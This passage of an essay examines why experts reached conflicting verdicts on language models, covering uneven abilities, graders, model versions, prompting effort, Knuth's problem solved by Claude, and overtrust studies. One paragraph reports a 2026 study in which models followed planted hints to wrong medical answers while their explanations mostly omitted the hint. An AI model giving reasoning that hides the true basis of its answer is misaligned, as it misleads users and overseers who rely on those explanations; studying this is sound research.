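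This is a good argument that a chatbot's knowledge is organised differently from an expert's, but a much weaker one that the chatbot can't do advanced work. Cash and Oppenheimer themselves explain that language models don't learn in stages, and they note that ChatGPT could solve undergraduate mathematics problems while often failing at simple addition. If a model doesn't need the basics to do the harder task, we can learn little about its ability at that task from its failure at the basics.

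Gowers preferred the opposite approach, saying it was more interesting to find out what ChatGPT could do well. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay by Dominic Coey, sets out when each approach makes sense. The best performance matters most when one success is enough and checking is easy. For example, a model that proves a theorem after 99 failed attempts has still proved it. The worst performance matters most when one failure can do irreversible harm, as Tamayo-Sarver feared in the case of the ectopic pregnancy.

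For jobs made up of several steps, the answer depends on whether someone can separate them. Coey uses a model in which the output of a job is the product of the performance on each step. Suppose a job has three steps and all must go right. A person succeeds on each step 90% of the time, while a model succeeds 99% of the time on two of them and 50% on the other. The chances of finishing the job correctly are:

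- person alone: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%
- model alone: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 49%
- model for its two good steps, person for the other: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 88%

An expert would be right to adopt this model if they could hand over just two of the steps, but not if they had to hand over the whole job. The consultants' brand case shows the risk of not knowing which step to do yourself.

The choice also affects forecasts. Every model up to May 2026, when Coey was writing, made basic mistakes on some tasks. People who judged by the worst performance therefore saw slow progress, while those who judged by the best saw fast progress because the hardest task a model could do kept getting harder. Coey argues that the worst performance is a lagging indicator, because by the time an uneven model matches people on its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them on most others.

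Events in mathematics support him. Someone who dismissed models until they stopped failing simple questions would have been unprepared for the proofs of late 2026. But judging models by their best performance can also lead to wrong forecasts about a whole occupation. Agents now do much of the coding, for example, but companies still employ software engineers.

### The same answers, different graders

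Different tasks don't fully explain the disagreement, because experts who graded the same answers often disagreed. Kanjee's two doctors gave different scores to about a third of GPT-4's diagnoses, and METR's maintainers rejected a similar share of the human changes that their projects had already merged.

The consultants' experiment is a better test because several groups graded the same work on shoes without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much higher consultants with GPT-4 scored than those without it.

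| Graders | What they graded | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school graders | All 18 steps | 30% | 34% |
| Design students with footwear experience | All 18 steps | 36% | 39% |
| Design students with footwear experience | Creativity of the ideas in the first step | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | All 18 steps | 17% | 19% |

Every group preferred the work done with GPT-4. People with footwear experience were at least as impressed as business graders by the full set of answers, so outsiders weren't the only ones who saw a gain. The groups disagreed about the size of the gain, partly because they were judging different things. The human graders also scored the work lower than GPT-4 did. They gave the unaided consultants' answers an average of about 4.4 out of 10, while GPT-4 gave the same answers 7.1.

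On this evidence, changing the task can turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one, while changing the grader mostly affects how favourable the verdict is. Differences in task are therefore a strong explanation for the sharpest conflicts, such as the one between the two economics grades. They are a less convincing explanation for the conflict over diagnosis, where Tamayo-Sarver's and Kanjee's tests had fairly similar results, but Tamayo-Sarver called his results "not good" and Kanjee's team called GPT-4 promising.

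Experts can also disagree about an answer because their field is divided. Peskoff and Stewart's linguist gave one of YouChat's answers a 2 because she considered it invalid, but added that some linguists would agree with it. If one of those linguists had graded it, it might have got a 4 or a 5.

The brand case is the clearest example of the same work supporting opposite verdicts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked consultants and business students to rate how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them which brand was the right choice. The recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 18% to 25% higher than those written without it, although they were wrong more often. Even among the wrong recommendations, those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.5 points higher out of 10. Readers who didn't know the answer would therefore have preferred work that an informed reader would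 have marked as a failure.

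## Did they use different models and put in different effort?

GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as GPT-3.5 on the same economics exam, marked by the same professor. An economist who had tried only GPT-3.5 could easily have disagreed with one who had tried only GPT-4 about whether AI can do economics. Such disagreements were common in 2023, when the free ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5.

Donald Knuth published his opinion of language models in 2023 and again in 2026. He is a Stanford computer scientist who has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume reference work, since 1962.

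### Knuth's 20 questions

Knuth (2023) says that in April 2023 he thought up 20 questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to the free version of ChatGPT. He wrote all the questions before he saw any answers, and chose most of them to test quite different skills. One asked for a sonnet that is also a haiku, and another for a recipe using blueberries, granola and wonton skin.

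Knuth called the answers "extremely impressive" and thought the writing far better than 99% of what people produce. He also checked the facts. ChatGPT said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has 51 chapters and an epilogue, and gave chapter counts for three parts that added up. The book actually has a prelude and 77 chapters. (In his correction, Knuth counts four parts but lists five.) He remarked that the confident tone would convince almost anyone who didn't know the novel. He also believed that ChatGPT had invented a 1941 letter in which Winston Churchill praised the codebreakers at Bletchley Park.

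He ended by telling Wolfram that the topic was important but "emphatically not for me", and that he would leave such research to others. He made no forecast about later models.

The student had mentioned that GPT-4 did better than the system he could use. Within weeks, the GitHub user Jessime (2023) posted GPT-4's answers to the same questions in *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4*.

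| Question | Free ChatGPT, April 2023 | GPT-4, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the NASDAQ rise on Saturday? | Missed that the market is closed | Pointed out that exchanges don't normally trade at weekends |
| Write an essay without the word "the" | Obeyed only in the first paragraph | Obeyed throughout |
| Where in Japan will the sun be directly overhead on 4 July? | Named a city and a time | Correctly answered that it won't be |
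| What is an "optimystic"? | Suggested a misspelling | Explained it as a blend of "optimist" and "mystic" |
| Why does Mathematica give the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]? | Gave the wrong value for Mathematica's result | Gave the right value, with a doubtful explanation |
| Write a sentence of five-letter words | Five words of eight fitted | Six words of seven fitted; the last had six letters |
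| How many chapters are in *The Haj*? | 51 and an epilogue | 8 |
| What did Churchill think of Alan Turing? | Cited the invented letter | Dropped the letter but credited Churchill with a remark it gave no source for |

Someone who had tried only the free version would have underrated the best ChatGPT then available on most of these questions. They would still have been right about fabrication, because GPT-4's chapter count, an arbitrary fact like a birthday, was even further off. Invented sources became rare in Breen's historical work only with later models. Jessime posted only one answer to each question, and another attempt might have produced different mistakes.

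### Claude's Cycles

In *Claude's Cycles*, which begins "Shock! Shock!", Knuth (2026) reported on 28 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier.

The problem came up while he was writing a future volume of his book. One way to picture it is as a cube-shaped building with m rooms along each side. Each room has three one-way doors, one to the next room in each of the three directions, and the door out of the last room in a row leads back to the first. The task is to plan three round trips that each visit every room exactly once and together use every door exactly once. With m = 3, there are 27 rooms and 81 doors, so each trip uses 27 doors.

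Other mathematicians had proved long ago that no such plan exists for m = 2. Knuth had found one for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found plans by computer for every size from 4 to 16. Knuth wanted a single rule that works for all of them.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to record the result of each experiment before starting the next. Claude wrote and ran its own programs, in 31 numbered explorations:

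- Explorations 1 and 2 tried simple formulas and then a brute-force search, which was too slow even for m = 3.
- Exploration 15 sorted the rooms into layers, so that every door leads from one layer to the next.
- Exploration 20 used a partly random search and found a plan for m = 4.
- Exploration 25 concluded that such searches could find individual plans but not a general rule.
- Exploration 27 came close. It produced three trips that each visited every room but clashed with one another in a few of them. Exploration 29 showed that this approach could not work.
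- Exploration 30 returned to the plan from exploration 20 and found that, within each layer, the choice of door depended on only one coordinate of the room.
- Exploration 31 turned this pattern into a short program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

This took about an hour. Stappers then tested the program on every odd size up to 101 and found no failures. During the session, he had to restart Claude several times after errors, which lost some earlier results, and he kept having to remind it to write up its progress. But the coaching Knuth describes for the odd sizes was about keeping records, so the mathematical ideas seem to have been Claude's.

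Fifty successful tests don't prove a rule for infinitely many sizes, and Knuth supplied the proof himself. Number each room by its position (i, j, k), with each coordinate running from 0 to m − 1, and let s be the remainder on dividing i + j + k by m. The rooms with the same s form one layer. Claude's rule for the first trip is:

- when s = 0, move in direction i if j = m − 1, and otherwise in direction k
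- when s = m − 1, move in direction k if i = 0, and otherwise in direction j
- for any other s, move in direction k if i = m − 1, and otherwise in direction j.

The trip moves in direction i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. Between those moves it stays within a slab of m² rooms that share the same i, and Knuth had to show that it visits all of them before it leaves. In the first slab, k increases by 2 each time the trip returns to the layer s = 0, starting again from 0 after m − 1. For m = 5, the values of k are 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1. Steps of 2 reach every value when m is odd, but only half of them when m is even. Similar arguments cover the other slabs and the other two trips.

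Knuth also proved that exactly 760 rules of this general kind, including the one Claude found, work for all odd sizes. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had posted a machine-checked version of Knuth's proof by 4 March.

Claude got stuck on the even sizes, and eventually could no longer run its own programs correctly. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to find a rule for even sizes from 8 upwards. The pattern was much more complicated, and Knuth's correspondents expected a proof by hand to be messy. Ho gave the proof to the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro, which wrote *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026). Its main point is that the rule is trivial in all but two layers, which join what would otherwise be separate loops into complete trips. Ho told Knuth that he had not edited the paper.

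Knuth wrote that he would have to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days". His web page, *Recent News* (2026), describes the episode as the first time AI greatly surprised him, and lists three more surprises from GPT-5.4 in May. It also reports that a reader had used Claude to find a serious bug in a program Knuth had put online about 25 years earlier. By late November, readers with such tools were sending corrections to his books faster than he could read them, so he announced in *Moratorium* (2026) that he could not look at any reports sent after 25 November until he had caught up.

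The newer model clearly mattered, but other things also changed between Knuth's two verdicts. In 2023 he asked trivia questions and word puzzles, and the student sent each one to a program that could not run code. In 2026 Claude had an hour to work on a research problem that Knuth cared about, with a patient supervisor and a way to test every idea.

### Two groups talking past each other

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described a similar division in April 2026. He said one group had tried the free ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and formed its opinion from its silly mistakes. The other group paid for the newest models, used them professionally through agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks.

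Both groups were describing real products. Willison (2026) adds that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though many people would expect it to be the smartest version because they can talk to it. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024.

Karpathy thought that progress had been much faster in programming, mathematics and research than in writing or advice, so paying was not enough to put someone in the second group. One reason he gave was that reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts at a task and strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can score code by running tests on it, millions of times if necessary, but an essay is much harder to score. His other reason was that businesses pay more for coding tools, so the companies concentrate on them. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects this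 to an earlier essay in which Karpathy argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate.

Knuth's problem fits this account well. A short program can check whether three trips use every door once, so Claude could find out immediately whether an idea had worked. There was no such check for the chapters of *The Haj*. The account also helps explain why historians saw faster progress in transcription, which has a right answer, than in interpretation. But Karpathy was generalising from what he read on social media and offered no measurements. His two groups also differ in the model, the tools and the kind of work, so his account doesn't separate their effects.

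### Old versions in new publications

An expert's opinion can also be out of date by the time readers see it. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* acknowledges that a newer version than the one it tested was already available when the paper was published. This matters because versions can differ a good deal. *Evaluation of the quality and quantity of artificial intelligence-generated responses*, for instance, found GPT-4 more accurate than GPT-3.5 on questions about anaesthesia.

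*Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses to patient-based questions in Ophthalmology* tested only GPT-3.5, an older model, because it was the version the public could use for free. That made sense for a study of what patients were likely to read, but the results can't show what the best model of the time could do for an eye doctor.

Readers often can't tell which model an expert used. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of 137 studies, found that only 59 gave ChatGPT's model number and 54 gave the date of the test. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* found that more than half of 45 exam studies gave no exact date. The date matters even when readers know the version, because OpenAI updated the knowledge in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023 without changing their names.

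*A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* was more careful. It put 1,041 questions to GPT-4 in September 2023 and to GPT-4o the following summer, then gave the questions that both had failed to o1-preview and two later models. It records the dates, so readers know what each result describes. But it tested the last three models only on those failed questions, so it can't show whether they would have missed any that GPT-4 or GPT-4o got right.

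### What more effort can do

*Elicitation* is the effort someone puts into getting a model's best work. It includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, and letting the model try again. Several studies have measured how much elicitation changes a single model's results.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) used prompts alone to raise GPT-4's score above 90% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. No model had reached that level before. GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2, a model that its developers had trained further on medical data and guided with prompts by expert clinicians. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method, which has three parts:

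1. For each new question, software finds similar questions with known answers and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 itself has written, and the model reasons in the same way about the new question.
3. The model answers several times with the options in a different order, and the software combines the answers.

The third part needs a fixed list of options, and the researchers left extending it to other kinds of question for later work. A doctor who types in one description of a patient and reads one reply uses none of these parts.

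Tools and retries can have larger effects. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple set-up on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems. The best public set-up for the same model got 62.2%. Such set-ups typically had separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing tests, and let the model retry. Some of the gain came from designing the set-up around this benchmark, so a programmer shouldn't expect to double a model's success on other work.

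On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1% in an outside evaluation that already used a method for boosting performance. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) found that each model solved five of the six problems when it repeatedly checked its solutions for errors and revised them. The results for Gemini and Grok are more reliable because both models came out before the competition and can't have seen the problems in training.

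A little arithmetic shows why repeated attempts help so much. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Someone who tries once will usually report failure, while someone who tries five times will usually report success if they can recognise the correct attempt and the attempts do not all repeat the same mistake.

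Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such improvements by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same gain. They estimated more than five times as much for most techniques and over 20 times as much for some. They didn't run new experiments, and some of the techniques need further training that an ordinary user can't do. Still, the results of two experts with the same subscription could differ as much as if one of them had used a considerably larger model.

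Most experts in the early years put little effort into their prompts, or at least didn't report it. Of the 137 studies of health advice, 136 didn't describe testing or improving their prompts.

Methods for getting good work out of models also kept improving after experts made their early judgments. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents and keeps a long proof as a document they can revise. The system produced draft proofs of 46 and 75 pages for two simple rules that solve the even case of Knuth's problem. Someone using a chat window could not easily get a proof that long from the same models.

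### Same version, different verdicts

Experts often disagreed even when they used the same version of a model, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The two economics professors both used GPT-4, Breen and the Seshat team both used GPT-4o, and Kung's team and Tamayo-Sarver both used GPT-3.5.

Effort may explain part of these conflicts, since Breen set GPT-4o up for historical work and gave it documents to read. But the tasks also differed, and the kind of task can matter a great deal even when the model and the effort stay the same.

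In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson used the same two systems, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, but each wrote different problems. Davis later noted that the problem sets reflect the interests and tastes of the people who wrote them. On Aaronson's calculations, which were of natural interest, GPT-4 got 65% completely right with Wolfram Alpha and 60% with Code Interpreter. On Davis's more tedious calculations, it got 19% and 31%.

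If Davis and Aaronson had each tested only his own calculations and published separately, Davis would have reported that GPT-4 usually failed and Aaronson that it usually succeeded. The results differed much less between tools than between the two authors' calculations.

Knuth came across the same unevenness in GPT-4 in May 2023. He had asked Wolfram how to convert a certain kind of number in Wolfram's own programming language, and Wolfram gave him a workable method. Wolfram then asked GPT-4 the same question, and it produced the one-line solution Knuth had been looking for. Knuth called it the best possible answer. The same month, Jessime posted GPT-4's claim that *The Haj* has eight chapters. One good answer from a better model on a small task evidently didn't change Knuth's mind about AI in general, since he dates his first great surprise to 2026.

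Some disputes had nothing to do with the model or the effort. Katz's team and Martínez accepted the same GPT-4 score on the bar exam but disagreed about its percentile. Peskoff and Stewart's ten experts were split over whether to recommend ChatGPT for professional use, even though the researchers had collected all the answers, so no expert could use a different version or prompt more skilfully.

Differences between models are a much better explanation for verdicts that changed over time, such as Tao's and Caplan's. An expert who tried the free ChatGPT in early 2023 and never went back may have described it accurately, but that description is no longer a guide to what AI can do.

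## Could they see the errors?

Two experts can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer if only one of them notices that it is wrong. People who know the subject can recognise a wrong answer, while people who know the model can guess where its wrong answers are likely to be and check there. A law professor who has never used ChatGPT knows only the subject, and a student who uses it all day may know only the model.

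### Wrong answers that programmers missed

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022 because the wrong ones looked good. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues measured how often the answers were wrong and how often readers noticed. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, 517 of the site's questions and checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and other sources.

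"Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?" found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The share was 45% for the site's most viewed questions and 58% for its least viewed. In about half of the wrong answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Only 2% of the mistakes in its code were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately.

Kabir and colleagues then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of unlabelled answers to the same question, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. The programmers could search the web and run code, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to spot the wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had got five of the study's eight questions wrong, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if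 the programmers had ignored accuracy. The 77% is therefore less bad than it sounds, but preferring an answer was clearly no sign that it was right.

A miss rate of 39% is enough to produce a lot of disagreement. If two such programmers independently read the same wrong answer, the chance that exactly one of them notices is

2 × 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 48%

The real figure is probably lower, since some errors are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one.

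Six of the 12 participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect. Seven participants said that clear, logical explanations had convinced them. Overall, participants identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so they missed errors even though they usually knew which text came from the machine.

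Time probably mattered too. Participants got through about five questions each in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer. Checking an answer takes time as well as skill, so a rushed expert can miss errors that a slower reader would catch, especially now that style no longer reveals a bad argument, as Tao warned about proofs.

Experts' knowledge is also narrower than their job titles suggest. Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, was working outside his usual area of law, and Breen, a history professor, did not mention some mistranslations that a Latinist would probably have caught.

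### Experts and lay readers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested how people judge answers they can't easily check. They wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property in Britain, and collected advice on each from GPT-4o and from a specialist lawyer. Members of the public rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

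| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were slightly more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know where it came from. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. In a third experiment, participants tried to identify the source. Given one text by a lawyer and one by the model, they would have rated the lawyer's text as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

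Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right, so the preference for GPT-4o may not be a mistake. But one of their examples shows what a lay reader could miss. A client's father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and described an offence of causing an obstruction. The lawyer took the ticket to refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking a traffic order on a particular road. Both replies read smoothly, and someone without legal training has little reason to prefer the lawyer's.

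PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes an experiment that varied the accuracy of a model's medical answers. Participants could not tell the model's answers from doctors' answers. They rated the model's most accurate answers highest, so they had some sense of quality, but they rated its low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'.

Experts and lay people graded the same answers for *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), a study of abuse carried out through phones, accounts or trackers. Lay participants rated how confident they would be in following each answer and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts had judged perfect and the rest. They had most confidence in a chatbot called Aimee, which supplied only two of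 the 22 perfect answers in the analysis, while GPT supplied ten. An answer can be easy to follow and still leave out something important, so the two groups' verdicts could differ partly because they were judging different qualities.

Experts don't always see more than lay people. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and licensed therapists rated models' answers above therapists' answers on every quality the researchers asked about, including clarity, encouragement and respect. A lay reader can judge those three almost as well as a professional. The therapists were still reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information.

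It is risky for a reader who doesn't know the subject to judge an answer by the reasoning that comes with it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 100 medical exam questions, which the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When a hint naming a wrong option was added, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. When they did, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Someone reading the explanations would usually see a medical argument that left out the hint behind the answer.

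Having an answer at hand can also make people less aware of what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI admitted they didn't know 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%.

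### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a related habit among newspaper readers in his speech "Why Speculate?", which Geer (2015) says he gave in La Jolla, California. Someone reads a story about their own field, finds it full of errors, then turns the page and trusts the foreign news. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, joking that a famous name would make the idea seem more important.

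If the idea applies to AI, experts should be harsh about a model in their own field and generous about it elsewhere. In *Gell-Mann Amnesia and AI* (2024), on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner described asking GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, what happens to the quantity of oil bought and sold when the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The right answer depends on whether demand rose or supply fell. The model answered that buyers wanted less, sellers offered more and the market was still in equilibrium, which is a contradiction. Sumner also read an essay on inflation by the stronger o1 and found that it missed the main reasons why an old relationship in monetary economics had broken down. He concluded that o1 was not a good economist. "But outside my field, I'm already highly impressed," he wrote.

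Some writers now treat the effect as established. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) states that users who reliably find errors in their own field often still trust the same system in fields they don't know. It cites two blog posts as support, one of them Sumner's.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) comes closest to a test. In the study, 240 people worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy was different for each task. Participants estimated its accuracy along the way and chose whether to accept its output. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

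So people keep some of what they have learned when they move to another subject, but lose most of it. By this measure, an expert who lowered their opinion of a model by 30 points after seeing it fail in their own field would start 9 to 12 points lower in the next one. The participants were not experts moving out of their own field, though, so the experiment can't show whether experts would carry over more or less.

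It is also unclear how much the errors experts find in their own field should lower their trust in a model elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task, because a model's accuracy varies so much between tasks. Crichton thought starting afresh was a mistake. The variation favours Biswas and colleagues, since a weak essay on monetary economics is little evidence of how well a model translates from Portuguese. But some faults appear in many fields. Nearly all of Peskoff and Stewart's ten experts, in fields from toxicology to opera, found the chatbots' sourcing poor. An expert who catches an invented citation in their own subject should therefore expect more in other subjects.

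Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people notice a source's errors in their own field but trust it in others, can't explain why two historians or two doctors disagreed about their own subject. It may explain why general assessments of AI were often more favorable than those of specialists, because anyone who judges all of a model's work lacks expertise in most of it.

### Learning from use

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a model is by using it. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly physics and probability puzzles on which students had averaged 47% right when choosing between two options. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a model that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. For the first four, one group's model always defended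 the right answer and another's always defended the wrong one. The table shows how often the models persuaded people.

| | Model that had been right | Model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see it | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned which models to trust when they got feedback, but learned nothing without it; the difference in the bottom row is within chance. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building up as they used a good model. This result comes from five conversations, not months of use, but it suggests that long experience teaches people about a model only if they find out about its errors.

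Surveys of ordinary users gave similar results. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people who used the tools were no more or less likely than non-users to think that the tools often make mistakes, but people who found them useless were nearly four times as likely to think so as people who found them very useful. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that models would make. Heavy users, paying users and people who had used GPT-4o itself predicted its choices no better than anyone else. Predicting a choice is different from predicting an error, but it is a fair test of whether users learn how a model behaves.

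Some evidence suggests that people who use AI more also trust it too much. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used such tools most tended to rely most on a model's advice. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. It also cites a study in which trust in AI agents rose more among less skilled workers after they had used them. The review raises the untested possibility that trust grows fastest where it is least justified.

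None of this proves that use causes overtrust, because people who already trust a model will use it more. Some users do become more careful. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) still trusted models despite fabrications, but said they adjusted that trust to their past experience and to what was at stake. They often limited their use for academic or professional work. These are self-reports, which can be unreliable, as when METR's developers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

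Excessive caution is a mistake too, as with the doctors who did no better with GPT-4 available although it outscored them on its own.

Professions differ in how soon they get feedback. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds, and a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. A historian may never learn that a plausible interpretation rests on a misreading, and a doctor may not hear what happened to a patient who went home. A programmer should therefore learn more about a model's faults from years of use than a historian would, though programmers get no immediate signal about code that runs but does the wrong thing.

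### Faults that later models no longer have

Knowing how a model fails can make someone a much better judge of it. The Minnesota professors knew that ChatGPT invented citations and warned their readers, while Schwartz did not know and put invented cases in a brief.

Economists call Sumner's oil question a trap because people tend to reason from the price change without asking what caused it. One commenter on his post added a request to avoid that fallacy, ran GPT-4o four times, and got three perfect answers and one good one. Another found that Claude corrected itself when he named the mistake. Both needed to know the economics, and to know that a model may avoid an error if warned.

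But the same post shows how knowing about a model's failures can mislead people. The model that got Sumner's question wrong was, according to one commenter, the weakest OpenAI offered. Other readers gave the question to o1, which answered correctly, and Sumner added an update to say so. If nobody had checked, he and his readers might have kept citing an error that the better model didn't make.

People are slow to give up such impressions. Biswas and colleagues found that participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence. Suppose a critic has seen a model get 4 answers out of 10 right, and then sees its successor get 9 out of 10. Pooling all 20 answers gives

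(4 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 65%

A critic who moves only halfway from 40% to 65% ends up at 52.5%, and expects the new model to fail almost half the time although it has just failed one time in ten. Even 65% is too low if the new model is a different system, because pooling the two models' answers assumes they are evidence about the same thing.

Developers may also fix faults sooner when critics publish them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models quoted by Econlib, has the impression that developers train new versions on almost everything critics post about the old ones. If he is right, a critic's list of failures is a poor guide to a later model's errors, and anyone who retests the model with that list will overestimate how much it has improved.

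Warnings about a kind of error stay useful longer than particular examples of it. A lawyer who learned in 2023 that models invent cases had good reason to check citations in November 2026, when courts were still finding fabricated ones, though less often than at the start of the year.

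## Did their professions set different standards?

Experts who notice the same errors can still disagree about how much the errors matter. Kanjee's team and Tamayo-Sarver, for instance, got fairly similar diagnostic results but judged them very differently. Other experts may also have agreed about what a model did but disagreed about what counts as competent. Several professions have now written down what they expect of work done with AI, so their standards can be compared.

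### What each field refuses to accept

Historians took a while to agree on rules. In September 2023 the *American Historical Review* ran a forum on AI, in which R. Darrell Meadows and Joshua Sternfeld wrote that the subject often forces historians to question basic concepts such as "truth, evidence, and authenticity". *What Is History in the Age of AI?*, the American Historical Association's description of a later conference panel, quotes them and adds that historians had not yet formed a collective response.

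The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education*, which the association approved in July 2025, includes a table of uses that a teacher might allow. Students may ask a model for a starter bibliography if they check every reference and also search other databases. Putting a model's reference in a footnote without checking the original is "never acceptable". Students also may not copy a model's summary of a book into a literature review without reading the book.

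The footnote rule protects readers from invented sources, so it would matter less if a model never invented any. The rule about summaries would still apply however good models became, because a student who read even a perfect summary would not have read the book.

The American Bar Association issued an ethics opinion on generative AI in 2024. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* explains that the duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what these tools can and can't do, and to keep that understanding up to date. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the circumstances. The Bar Examiner, the magazine of the organisation that writes the bar exam, called uncritical reliance on a model "almost certainly malpractice". By this standard, a lawyer can competently use a tool that sometimes invents cases,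 provided they catch the inventions, which the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* failed to do.

In medicine, the disqualifying fault is harm to a patient. Tamayo-Sarver gave more weight to one ectopic pregnancy that ChatGPT missed than to the diagnoses it got right. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a paper on how people talk about AI, argues against demanding perfection. Doctors make mistakes too, so a system that made fewer could help many patients even if it sometimes failed.

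A mathematical argument with a gap isn't yet a proof, however good the rest is. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a statement of values endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that proofs offer the highest degree of certainty. It places responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors", even when a machine did much of the work.

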